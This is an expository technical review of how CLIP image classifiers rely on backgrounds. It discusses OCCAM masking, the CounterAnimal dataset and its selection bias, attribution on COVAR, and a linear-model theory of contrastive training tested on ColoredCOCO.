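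Any use the zero-shot models make of the background must come from pre-training and the class descriptions, and the wording of those descriptions may matter a great deal. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) compared each image with the names of individual bird species, then sorted the best-matching species into water and land birds. With this method, OpenAI's larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, reached 83.6% accuracy on the worst group.

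Model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a weaker CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder still reached 72.9% with the species names. "Landbird" is a rare word in captions, and a description containing it may match a picture of land almost as well as a picture of a bird. A species name gives the text encoder something more specific to match.

### OCCAM

If backgrounds cause these errors, removing them before the encoder sees the image should help. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this with a procedure called OCCAM (Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks), which requires no further training of the encoder. It has five steps:

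1. A segmentation model divides the image into regions, ideally one for each object. Simple rules discard tiny fragments and regions that touch most of the image's corners and sides, which are probably background.
2. For each remaining region, OCCAM paints everything else grey, crops the image to a square around the region and resizes it to the original size.
3. The image encoder produces a separate embedding for each masked image.
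4. A scoring rule selects the region most likely to be the main object.
5. The classifier uses only the selected region.

The fourth step is the hardest, since a picture may contain a bird, a branch and a boat. Rubinstein and colleagues tried two main scoring rules. The "class-aided" rule selects the region to which the model gives the highest probability of the true label. It cannot work in practice, because anyone who knew the true label would not need a classifier. The other rule needs no label. It runs five CLIP models on each region and calculates the entropy of each model's predictions,

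H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the probability of class c. Entropy is low when a model puts nearly all the probability on one class, so a low average suggests that the region shows a recognisable object.

The table gives results for CLIP ViT-L/14 on four tests with misleading surroundings. The first two are Waterbirds and the mixed-rand version of ImageNet-9. The third, UrbanCars, shows city and country cars against city or country backgrounds, each with an extra object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The fourth is the background part of ImageNet-D, a set of pictures made by an image generator that show objects in unexpected places, such as plates in a swimming pool. The results are worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and UrbanCars and ordinary accuracy for the other two.

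| Test | Whole image | Object selected without the label | Object selected with the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| Waterbirds | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| ImageNet-9, mixed-rand | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-D, background | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% |

The last column shows what the encoder could do if someone pointed out the right object. The column before it is a better guide to what a user could expect from a working system. In that column, the gain on Waterbirds shrinks from 12.4 points to 3.2, and accuracy on ImageNet-9 is lower than with the whole image. Selecting the wrong region does more harm than leaving the background in, because it removes the object.

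Using the true label could also inflate the scores if the encoder represented a patch of water much like a waterbird, because the class-aided rule might then select the water and count the answer as correct. Rubinstein and colleagues checked for this on Waterbirds, where the exact outline of every bird is available. In a random sample of 100 images, the rule selected something other than the bird in only five. Using the exact outlines gave 96.7% on the worst group, slightly more than the 96.0% in the table, so the inflation on Waterbirds is probably small.

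Cropping also enlarges the object, so some of the improvement may not come from removing the background. A variant without cropping still helped. It used AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the mask as an extra input and keeps the rest of the picture. With the class-aided rule, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 79.8% to 89.1%.

The encoder can therefore recognise nearly all of these birds when the background is removed. Because OCCAM changes the image before encoding it, this result does not show how much information about the bird survives in the embedding of the whole image. That embedding might describe the bird just as well, but the comparison with the class names might give too much weight to the background.

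### Limits of edited images

A model can fail on an image with a swapped background because the image looks strange, even if the model doesn't rely on the background. For example, a pasted bird may be as tall as the trees behind it, or float above the water with a jagged outline. CLIP's 91.9% on mixed-rand is therefore hard to interpret without its score on mixed-same. Waterbirds has a built-in control, because the birds on matching backgrounds are pasted too.

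Xiao and colleagues estimate that classifiers trained on the original ImageNet-9 pictures need the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. Strange edges may also inflate this estimate, because it counts every picture that a classifier gets right in the original and wrong in mixed-rand, including those where poor cutting caused the error.

Removing the object can also leave information behind. A network trained only on cut-out objects against black backgrounds scored about 23% on pictures with the objects removed, roughly twice the rate from guessing. The visible outline of the box covering the object shows the object's size, which is a clue to its class.

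Image generators can produce smoother pictures. Yadav and colleagues keep the object's pixels and use a generator to redraw everything around it from a prompt such as "lake" or "forest". They acknowledge that their results depend on the quality and variety of the generated pictures. Generators also introduce their own correlations. Xiao and colleagues did not use generators to fill the holes left by objects because a generator might have learned to complete a flower by adding an insect.

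Real photographs avoid these problems, but they usually differ in more than their backgrounds. OCCAM narrowed but did not close the accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds on CounterAnimal, a collection of real animal photographs.

### Context as evidence

Context is sometimes useful for identifying an object. Singla and colleagues give the example of a burning match whose flame hides most of the matchstick. The flame is not part of the matchstick, but it is good evidence that one is there. In another picture, context misleads the network, which labels a fireboat an airship because of the cloudy sky.

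They also compared correct and incorrect predictions class by class, using the neurons that the crowd workers labelled. In 84 classes, images wrongly assigned to the class had stronger spurious features and weaker core features than correctly classified ones, which suggests that the context caused the errors. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and the context seemed to correct mistakes about the object.

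Bayes' rule shows when context should count. Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and that, within each class, the bird's appearance is independent of its background. The odds that a picture shows a waterbird are then

odds = L(bird) × L,

where each L is the probability of seeing that evidence with a waterbird, divided by its probability with a landbird. In the Waterbirds training set, a water background appears behind 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds, so L is 19.

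If a blurred outline favours "landbird" by 3 to 1, water in the background changes the odds to 19/3, or about 6 to 1, in favour of "waterbird". "Waterbird" is then the best answer as long as birds appear against their usual backgrounds. But in the balanced test set L is 1, and the same answer would be wrong three times out of four.

If the bird is clearly visible and its shape and plumage favour "landbird" by 1,000 to 1, the odds are still about 53 to 1 for "landbird" after taking the water into account. A classifier that answers "waterbird" in this case gives the background more weight than its training data justify. Xiao and colleagues point out that people can recognise the object in most ImageNet pictures, and conclude that the models they tested appear to rely on backgrounds more than people do.

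## CounterAnimal and the dispute over what its accuracy gap shows

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a test set that avoids the problems of edited images by using only real photographs. It compares photographs of the same kind of animal in front of two backgrounds. Wang, Lin and colleagues designed it for CLIP because most earlier tests target the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet, and CLIP may have learned other spurious cues from the web.

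### Building the test set

Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal in four steps:

1. They searched iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings, for animals that are also ImageNet classes. They collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each.
2. They removed mislabelled and damaged photographs, those showing several kinds of animal, and those in which the animal was largely hidden or not prominent.
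3. They labelled the background of each remaining photograph by hand, choosing from 14 options such as snow, grass, water, sky and tree. They left out photographs that were hard to assign.
4. They ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as possible answers. They kept an animal only if the model's accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the animal's "easy" group, and the one with the lowest became its "hard" group.

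CounterAnimal covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model that Wang and colleagues used for the selection recognised 97.62% of the polar bears on snow but only 70.91% of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees.

An earlier version of the paper, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* (2024), called the two groups "common" and "counter". The new names are more accurate, because the fourth step sorts backgrounds by the model's accuracy, not by how often they occur. Wang and colleagues checked frequency afterwards. They used a search tool to find the 100 images in LAION-5B, a larger web collection, that best matched each animal's name, and counted the backgrounds. The easy background was more frequent for about four fifths of the animals. Polar bears, for example, appeared on snow in 17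 of their 100 images and on grass in one.

But frequency does not explain every gap. Water snakes appeared in water 34 times and on the ground 29 times, yet the selection model recognised 68.9% of those in water and 1.2% of those on the ground, the largest gap in the set. The word "water" in the name may explain this gap, as "land" in "landbird" may explain one on Waterbirds.

### Model size, data quantity and filtering

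The table shows how different models perform on CounterAnimal. In the model names, B, L, H and bigG indicate size, from smallest to largest, and the number after the slash is the width in pixels of the patches the model divides an image into. The names of the web datasets include their approximate number of image-caption pairs. DataComp and DFN are datasets filtered strictly for quality.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
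|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used for the selection) | LAION-400M | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.11% | 52.17% | 20.94 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.00 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.08% | 56.56% | 16.52 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.03% | 70.61% | 14.42 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.90% | 63.31% | 17.59 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 |
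| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.38% | 70.28% | 15.10 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.57% | 76.96% | 10.61 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, larger input images | DFN-5B | 90.23% | 83.67% | 6.56 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 84.97% | 74.98% | 9.99 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.12% | 81.47% | 7.65 |

Every CLIP model in the table is less accurate on the hard photographs than on the easy ones. Training on five times as much LAION data reduces this drop by only one or two points. Model size makes more difference. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop shrinks from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the much larger ViT-bigG/14. Filtering the training data also helps. The drop for ViT-B/16 is 14.4 points when it is trained on DFN-2B, compared with 20.0 when it is trained on LAION-2B, which is similarly large but less carefully filtered.

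More accurate models usually lose less on a harder test, so Wang and colleagues also compared effective robustness and report the same conclusions. However, some pairs of models suggest that much of the gain from filtering and size is a general gain in accuracy, which also raises scores on the hard photographs. For example, the small ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B and OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14 both score about 85% on the easy photographs and about 70% on the hard ones.

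### The comparison with ImageNet models

The earlier version of the paper drew attention for finding that models trained on ImageNet were more robust than CLIP. With ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from the easy to the hard photographs by 9.99 points for the ImageNet model and 16.52 points for OpenAI's CLIP model. Part of this difference reflects overall accuracy, since the ImageNet model also scores 12 points higher on the easy photographs. The CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B is a fairer comparison because it matches the ImageNet model on the easy photographs, and its accuracy still falls 4.4 points more on the hard ones.

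The claim is not true of every CLIP model. The best one trained on filtered data loses only 6.56 points of accuracy, less than any of the 15 ImageNet models that Wang and colleagues tested.

A larger problem is that CounterAnimal contains only animals and backgrounds on which a CLIP model did badly. Suppose CLIP and ImageNet models rely on backgrounds equally often but for different animals. A test set made from CLIP's failures would then include most of the cases where CLIP fails but only some of those where ImageNet models fail, so the ImageNet models would look more robust.

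Wang and colleagues tested this by repeating the procedure with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as the selection model. They called the resulting test set CounterAnimal-I. The table gives the drop in percentage points on both test sets for four pairs of models with nominally the same architecture.

| Architecture | CounterAnimal: OpenAI CLIP | CounterAnimal: ImageNet | CounterAnimal-I: OpenAI CLIP | CounterAnimal-I: ImageNet |
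|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 18.3 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 19.1 | 13.6 | 21.0 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 23.5 | 15.5 | 19.8 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 10.0 | 17.1 | 18.4 |

The order reverses in all four pairs. The type of model that looks more robust is the one whose failures were not used to choose the test set. CounterAnimal therefore does not establish which type relies more on backgrounds overall. It does show that CLIP's robustness on ImageNet-based tests does not carry over to backgrounds chosen for their effect on CLIP.

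The two kinds of model share some weaknesses. Wang and colleagues list the backgrounds selected for nine animals in both test sets. For eight of the animals, the easy background is the same in both sets, which differ mostly in which background counts as hard. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) also supports this, and it did not select images by one CLIP model's failures. It ranked the images in each class by the strength of their spurious cues and compared 89 models on the top and bottom of the ranking. The accuracy gaps for each class correlated strongly between models, with an average r of 0.69. Architecture also matters. When Singla and colleagues added noise to the backgrounds of loggerhead turtle images, an ordinary ViT-B/32 lost 30.8 points, far less than either CLIP's ViT-B/32 or the ordinary ResNet-50.

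### Chance and wording in the selection

Selection can also produce a gap by chance. An average animal in CounterAnimal has about 159 easy and 132 hard photographs. If a model's true accuracy were 70% on both backgrounds, the measured difference would still have a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 159 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 132) ≈ 0.054,

or 5.4 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also picked the best and worst of several backgrounds, which widens the expected difference. A threshold of 5 points is therefore easy to pass by luck.

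Luck cannot explain most of the result, because the selection model's gap is at least 10 points for every animal and averages 30. But this average is inflated, and models that played no part in the selection give a cleaner estimate. The accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 drops by only 23.5 points, and that of a ViT-B/16 trained on the same LAION-400M data as the selection model drops by 20.9. For beavers, this ViT-B/16 is 9 points more accurate on the supposedly hard background.

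The wording of the class descriptions also contributed. The selection used a single template, "A photo of" followed by the class name. When Wang and colleagues instead averaged the text embeddings from 80 templates, the selection model's accuracy drop fell from 30.2 to 23.5 points. They conclude that the procedure overfitted more to the wording than to the particular model.

Other CLIP models are still clearly less accurate on the hard photographs, so chance and wording don't explain much of the gap. But all of these models were tested on the same photographs, so if the hard group for some animal happens to contain more blurred or awkward pictures, every model will do worse on it, whatever the background.

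### Unexpected components in CLIP's embeddings

A 2025 study appears to contradict the claim that CLIP is less robust, but it makes a different comparison. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for unexpected cues inside CLIP instead of inferring them from accuracy. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each internal representation x as a sum of a few components:

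x ≈ b + Σ aᵢvᵢ.

Here b is a constant, each vᵢ is a fixed direction that often corresponds to a recognisable visual pattern, and aᵢ is the strength of that pattern in the image. The autoencoder had 30,000 components but could use only 64 for any one image. Dreyer and colleagues named each component by comparing the images that activated it most with the class names of a larger version of ImageNet.

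They then estimated how much each component contributed to a prediction. If y is the cosine similarity between the image and a class description, the contribution of component j is the amount by which y would fall if aⱼ were set to zero. Calculating this separately for every component would be slow, so they used the approximation

Rⱼ ≈ aⱼ × ∂y/∂aⱼ.

A component is suspicious if it contributes a lot to a prediction but matches none of the expected names, or if its contribution on a new image is more than three standard deviations above its average on reference images. Across several CLIP models, Dreyer and colleagues found hundreds of surprising components. Many came from words with several meanings, compound nouns, writing in the image or peculiarities of the dataset. "Water snake" is a compound noun, which fits the suspicion that its name contributes to its very large gap on CounterAnimal.

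Dreyer and colleagues also found that CLIP's zero-shot classification was more robust to a dataset's spurious correlations than linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings. Both used the same encoder, so the finding concerns the choice of classifier and leaves open how CLIP compares with networks trained on ImageNet from the start. *Spuriosity Rankings* confirms the loss of effective robustness that Radford and colleagues saw when they fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's embeddings.

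These results are compatible with CounterAnimal's because Wang and colleagues designed the dataset to expose correlations from web data, and a zero-shot classifier can still use those correlations.

### Removing the background from CounterAnimal

If the backgrounds cause the gap, removing them should close it. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this with OCCAM, which cuts out the object before passing it to the encoder. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the gap fell from 15.0 points to 8.5 when OCCAM used the true label to select the object, and to 8.8 when it did not. The gap hardly changed for two stronger models trained on filtered data, staying at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B.

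Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs may simply be harder to classify, by about 8 to 10 points, and that backgrounds explain only part of the gap. If a drop of several points reflects the difficulty of the animals themselves, a model whose accuracy drops 7 points on CounterAnimal may make little use of these backgrounds.

The animals themselves may well differ between the easy and hard backgrounds. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, while one in water is usually standing. Black storks, pelicans and bramblings also have the sky as their hard background. Ptarmigans and arctic foxes have snow as their easy background and grass as their hard one, but both change colour with the seasons. On grass they often have brown summer coats instead of their familiar white ones, and removing the grass from the picture would not remove that difference.

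Some of the 6.5-point reduction in the gap after masking for OpenAI's model could come from OCCAM's cropping rather than from removing the background. With AlphaCLIP, which needs no cropping, the gap shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2 points, but AlphaCLIP still receives the background, which could also explain the smaller reduction. The cut-outs may also be worse for the hard photographs, for example when an animal's colour blends into the ground. Such errors would leave a gap even if the encoder did not use the background.

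The masking results suggest that the background plays a substantial role in the accuracy gap for OpenAI's model, though they don't show exactly how much it contributes. They give little reason to attribute any of the gap to the background for the two stronger models.

### Tracing errors to regions of the image

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, go further and argue that background errors make up only a small part of CLIP's failures on CounterAnimal. They reached this conclusion by estimating which parts of each image led to the model's answer. Their method, called Cluster-based Concept Importance, works on the patches into which a vision transformer divides an image:

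1. A clustering algorithm groups patches with similar embeddings. In a picture of a swan, one group might cover the swan and another the water.
2. For each group, the method blocks attention to its patches in every layer of the encoder. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer passes information between patches, so the final embedding now lacks the information from that group. The pixels stay the same, which avoids the odd edges left by cutting and pasting.
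3. The method measures how far the cosine similarity to the class description falls. If the similarity is s for the full image and sₖ with group k blocked, the drop is Δsₖ = s − sₖ.
4. Each group receives the weight wₖ = Δsₖ / Σⱼ Δsⱼ, its share of all the drops. Colouring the patches by weight gives a heatmap.

For each misclassified image, Agarwal and colleagues made a heatmap for the class the model wrongly predicted. They used a segmentation model, GroundedSAM, to separate the foreground from the background, then attributed the error to one or the other according to how the heatmap overlapped with each. For foreground errors, they used the language model GPT-4o to check whether the true and predicted classes look alike. If they did, as with a chimpanzee and a siamang, the error counted as fine-grained confusion.

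They applied this to a CLIP ViT-B/16, which misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. They attributed 6.23% to the background for the easy photographs and 7.26% for the hard ones, and 60.4% across CounterAnimal to fine-grained confusion. Since 60.4% is higher than either error rate, these percentages must be shares of the errors, not of all predictions. Background errors would then affect about 2.0% of the easy photographs (0.321 × 0.0623) and 3.4% of the hard ones (0.466 × 0.0726). This 1.4-point difference is only about a tenth of the 14.5-point accuracy gap.

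The heatmaps identify regions that affect classification. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels of ImageNet pictures with noise, accuracy fell faster than it did with the rankings from any competing method they tested. The foreground masks also agreed closely with hand-checked masks on another dataset.

But a region that contributes little to the similarity score can still determine the answer. Suppose a picture of a jaguar has a similarity of 0.27 to "cheetah" and 0.26 to "jaguar", so the model wrongly answers "cheetah". Blocking the background lowers these to 0.24 and 0.25, so the model correctly answers "jaguar". Blocking the animal instead lowers the similarity to "cheetah" to 0.15. The "cheetah" score falls by 0.03 without the background and by 0.12 without the animal, so the background gets 20% of the weight and the animal 80%. The method would class this as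 a foreground error, and GPT-4o would presumably call it fine-grained confusion, even though blocking the background corrects the answer.

These numbers are invented, but the situation should be common. Two similar animals get similar scores from their shape and fur, so a small contribution from the background can change which one the model predicts. A single error can therefore involve both fine-grained confusion and reliance on the background. A heatmap of the difference between the two similarities, s(cheetah) − s(jaguar), would come closer to showing what caused the error.

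The foreground masks may also include some spurious cues. Agarwal and colleagues instructed GroundedSAM to include all foreground objects, to capture distractors such as a bucket. If a model names an animal because of an object that often appears beside it, the error counts as foreground-driven. For these reasons, 6.23% and 7.26% are better read as the shares of errors in which the background dominates the similarity score than as the shares that the background causes.

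### COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues also built their own test set, COVAR, to vary one factor at a time. They selected 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including vehicles and furniture as well as animals. They then used an image-editing model, Emu2, to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a living room, a snowy landscape and a railway track, which produced 33,000 images. They made 11 more versions of each by changing the object's size, viewpoint, orientation or position, for a total of 396,000.

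OpenAI's ViT-B/16 was on average 23.78 points less accurate on the images with new backgrounds than on the original photographs. Accuracy fell little or not at all for three classes, and by more than 50 points for three others. At first sight, this seems to conflict with the claim that backgrounds cause so few errors on CounterAnimal.

Part of the explanation is that COVAR changes the background more drastically. CounterAnimal's hard backgrounds come from real photographs of the animals, whereas COVAR uses pairings such as a shark in a living room. The share of errors attributed to the background is also higher on COVAR (15.6%) than on CounterAnimal (6.7%).

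This still leaves most of the drop unexplained. The model misclassifies 47.8% of the images with new backgrounds, and 15.6% of those errors are attributed to the background, which is about 7.5% of the images. Even if the model had made no background errors on the original photographs, these errors could account for less than a third of the 23.78-point drop.

The remainder has two plausible explanations, which the published figures do not separate. The attribution method may miss cases in which the background decides between similar classes, or the editing may have made the objects harder to recognise. Agarwal and colleagues told Emu2 to leave the object intact, but they compared its output with unedited photographs. A control like the mixed-same pictures in ImageNet-9 would have Emu2 redraw each object's usual surroundings.

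In COVAR, the background had more influence on the answer when the object was smaller, because a smaller object provides less evidence. This also complicates the argument about CounterAnimal, since Agarwal and colleagues list scale among the factors that make photographs hard for reasons other than the background. When they shrank the object within a larger generated scene, the ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the share of errors driven by the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy almost as much, to 26.1%, but the background share rose only to 16.8%, so viewpoint is a better example of a difficulty that has little to do with the background. Size probably matters less in CounterAnimal than in COVAR, since Wang and colleagues removed photographs in which the animal was not prominent.

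The comparison of models also looks different on COVAR. Among models trained on LAION-2B, accuracy on the new backgrounds rose only from 59.7% for ViT-L/14 to 61.6% for the much larger ViT-bigG/14, and the background share of errors rose from 16.9% to 17.8%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that carefully selected training data reduces reliance on backgrounds, but their figures are mixed. For ViT-L/14, the share was 15.7% with DataComp, slightly below the 16.9% with LAION-2B. For ViT-B/32, it was 23.6% with DataComp and 14.0% with OpenAI's data. A SigLIP 2 model had a share of 25.3%, although it was one of the more accurate models, classifying 63.3% of the images correctly.

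CLIP's wrong answers are stronger evidence that it relies on backgrounds than the size of its accuracy drop. When Agarwal and colleagues grouped CLIP's predictions by background, they found that railway tracks often led to "locomotive" or "bullet train", even when the object had nothing to do with trains. In one picture, the model mistook a spider on a beach for a crab. Poor image editing could make the spider hard to recognise, but it would not explain why the wrong answer fits the beach.

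## How contrastive pre-training ties backgrounds to class names

A CLIP model that mistakes a spider on a beach for a crab has linked the word "crab" to beaches. CLIP's training data do not mark which part of an image a caption describes, so the model can learn which part a word refers to only from which images and words occur together.

### The contrastive loss

Training adjusts the encoders to reduce a number called the loss. Take a batch of N images with their captions, and let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of image i and caption j. The loss for image i is

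ℓᵢ = −log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ),

where τ is a positive number, the temperature, that controls how much differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true caption out of all N captions in the batch. CLIP's full loss adds the same expression for finding the right image for each caption, and averages over the batch.

Anything in an image that helps distinguish its caption from the others can lower this loss. Suppose a batch has 1,000 captions, and 50 of them belong to pictures of water. A model that recognises nothing gives each caption a probability of 0.1%, for a loss of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. A model that can only detect water can divide the probability among the 50 captions, which lowers the loss on those pictures to ln 50 ≈ 3.9. One of those captions may read "a mallard" and not mention water. The model can use the water in that picture only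 if its text encoder places "a mallard" close to images of water.

Recognising the duck would lower the loss further, because fewer captions in the batch are about ducks than about water. The water still helps the model find the caption "a mallard" when the duck is small, blurred or half hidden, though it would not if the model could recognise every duck perfectly. The encoder also needs to represent water for captions such as "sunset over the lake".

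### A linear model of CLIP

Deep networks trained with this loss are hard to analyse, so theorists study a simpler version. *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data* (2023) showed that with linear encoders, contrastive training amounts to a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into its strongest components. Wang and colleagues used this result in the CounterAnimal paper to explain why CLIP uses backgrounds.

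In the linear model, the image encoder multiplies an image vector x by a matrix W_I, and the text encoder multiplies a caption vector t by a matrix W_T. Similarity is the plain dot product of the two results:

sᵢⱼ = (W_I xᵢ) · (W_T tⱼ) = xᵢᵀ M tⱼ, with M = W_Iᵀ W_T.

The simplified loss drops the logarithm and the exponentials. It is the average similarity of mismatched pairs, minus the average similarity of matched pairs, plus a penalty that keeps M from growing without limit:

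L = [1/(n(n−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ sᵢⱼ − (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢᵢ + (ρ/2)‖M‖².

Here n is the number of pairs, ρ sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. Every similarity is linear in M, so the first two terms together equal −Σ MₖₗSₖₗ, summed over all entries, where

S = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢtᵢᵀ − [1/(n(n−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ xᵢtⱼᵀ.

S is the cross-covariance of images and captions. Its entry Sₖₗ is large if feature k of the image and feature l of the caption tend to be high or low together. Setting the derivative of the loss, −S + ρM, to zero gives the best solution:

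M = S/ρ.

If the embeddings have enough dimensions to reproduce all of S, the trained model links each image feature to each caption feature in proportion to their covariance. With fewer dimensions, the model keeps only the strongest components of S. The formula applies equally to features that define a word and features that usually accompany it.

### A worked example

Wang and colleagues apply this to images with two underlying features, one for the object and one for the background. The example below simplifies their model and uses invented numbers.

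Let the label y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The object feature z₁ equals y plus random noise with variance 0.25, since birds of the same type do not all look alike. The background feature z₂ is +2 for water and −2 for land, and its sign matches y 95% of the time. Captions contain the same two features as the images.

The description "a photo of a waterbird" has an object feature of +1. Its background feature is 0 because it mentions no background. The model's preference for "waterbird" over "landbird" therefore depends on how strongly each image feature covaries with the object feature of the captions:

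- The object's weight is the average of z₁², which is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.
- The background's weight is the average of z₁z₂, which is 2 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.8.

A typical waterbird on water scores 1.25 × 1 + 1.8 × 2 = 4.85, so the model classifies it correctly. A typical waterbird on land scores 1.25 − 3.6 = −2.35, so the model classifies it as a landbird. With this background, the bird's object feature would have to exceed 2.88 for the model to classify it correctly, which happens for fewer than one waterbird in 10,000.

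This classifier is about 95% accurate on data like its training data. A classifier that used only the object would be 97.7% accurate on the same data, so the model uses the less reliable feature.

The background feature outweighs the bird feature because of its magnitude. Doubling that magnitude doubles both the weight the model learns and the value this weight multiplies when the model classifies a new image. If the background feature were ±1 instead of ±2, its weight would be 0.9, and a typical waterbird on land would score 1.25 − 0.9 = 0.35. The model would then correctly classify about 71% of the birds on the wrong background.

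### The CounterAnimal theorem

Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let μ be the size of the background feature, relative to an object feature of size 1, and let σ² be the variance of the object feature. Their theorem requires four conditions:

- The background agrees with the label almost always.
- The object feature varies more than the background feature does.
- There are many image-caption pairs, and the image and caption vectors are at least comparably long.
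- The background is large enough, with μ ≥ (σ² + 2)/2.

Under these conditions, the zero-shot classifier makes few errors when the background agrees with the label, but very probably misclassifies at least about half of the images when the background disagrees with it.

The published proof mistakenly gives the background's weight as 2μp − 1, where p is the probability that background and label agree, but the covariance in the model is μ(2p − 1). The proof also sets the background's size in the test images to 1 instead of μ. Both expressions are correct only if μ = 1. The conclusion still holds after these corrections, because the threshold for a nearly perfect correlation becomes μ ≥ √(1 + σ²), which is never higher than the theorem's threshold.

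The condition on size matters most and is the hardest to check in practice. Wang and colleagues interpret μ as how much of the image the background takes up, but they do not measure it for any real dataset or encoder. The theorem therefore shows that contrastive training can tie a background to a class name even when the object is the better cue, but not how often this happens in web data.

### ColoredCOCO

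To test the theory on real CLIP models, Wang and colleagues built ColoredCOCO, which shows nine classes of everyday objects on coloured backgrounds. In the training images, each class appears on its own colour 80% of the time and on one of ten random colours otherwise. The shifted test images show objects on other classes' colours.

Two of OpenAI's CLIP models were fine-tuned in three ways. The first two used CLIP's own contrastive loss, one with captions that named only the object and the other with captions that also named the background colour. The third used standard supervised training with a new classifier on the image encoder.

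| Model | Training | Usual colours | Other classes' colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None (zero-shot) | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Contrastive, object in caption | 95.7% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Contrastive, object and colour in caption | 94.1% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 94.4% | 5.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | None (zero-shot) | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Contrastive, object in caption | 97.9% | 21.0% |
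| ViT-B/16 | Contrastive, object and colour in caption | 97.1% | 1.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | 94.8% | 1.3% |

On the shifted images, most of the fine-tuned models score far below the 11% that random guessing would give, which suggests they name the class that the colour belongs to. Wang and colleagues conclude that the contrastive loss gives no meaningful robustness over supervised training. The ViT-B/16 with object-only captions is a partial exception at 21.0%, but it still loses 77 points.

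The fine-tuned models can still recognise the objects, and the colour overrides the object only when it is associated with another class. A classifier that used only the colours would get about 80% of the usual images right, plus a few by chance. The ResNet-50 trained with object-only captions reached 95.7%, so it must have correctly classified more than three quarters of the images with random colours.

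Before fine-tuning, the models lost less than 2 points, presumably because web captions do not link these objects to these colours. This fits the theory that the correlation comes from the training data. But fine-tuning on a small artificial dataset differs from pre-training on the web, where captions are more varied and most correlations are probably weaker.

Wang and colleagues also considered whether CLIP's text encoder had failed to capture the meaning of the captions. In another experiment, with coloured handwritten digits, they replaced the captions with an exact code for the digit and the colour. With two classes, and with both the digit and the colour matching the label 90% of the time, contrastive and supervised training each reached about 72% accuracy on randomly coloured digits. This agreement is limited evidence because, as Wang and colleagues note, such a code reduces the contrastive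 objective to classifying the digit and the colour separately. It therefore differs from supervised training only by an extra classifier for colour.

### Unlimited data

Training on more pairs from the same source gives the model a more precise estimate of the covariances in S but does not change the covariances themselves. *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for a different contrastive loss, to explain why CLIP recognises the backgrounds in Waterbirds more reliably than the birds.

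Their images also have an object feature, which varies around the label, and a background feature. Each caption states only one fact, either the type of bird or the type of background. The loss is

L = −2 E[φ(x) · ω(t)] + E′[(φ(x) · ω(t))²],

where φ and ω are the image and text encoders, E is the average over matched pairs, and E′ is the average over images and captions drawn independently. Setlur and colleagues minimise this loss over the whole distribution instead of a sample, which is equivalent to having unlimited data.

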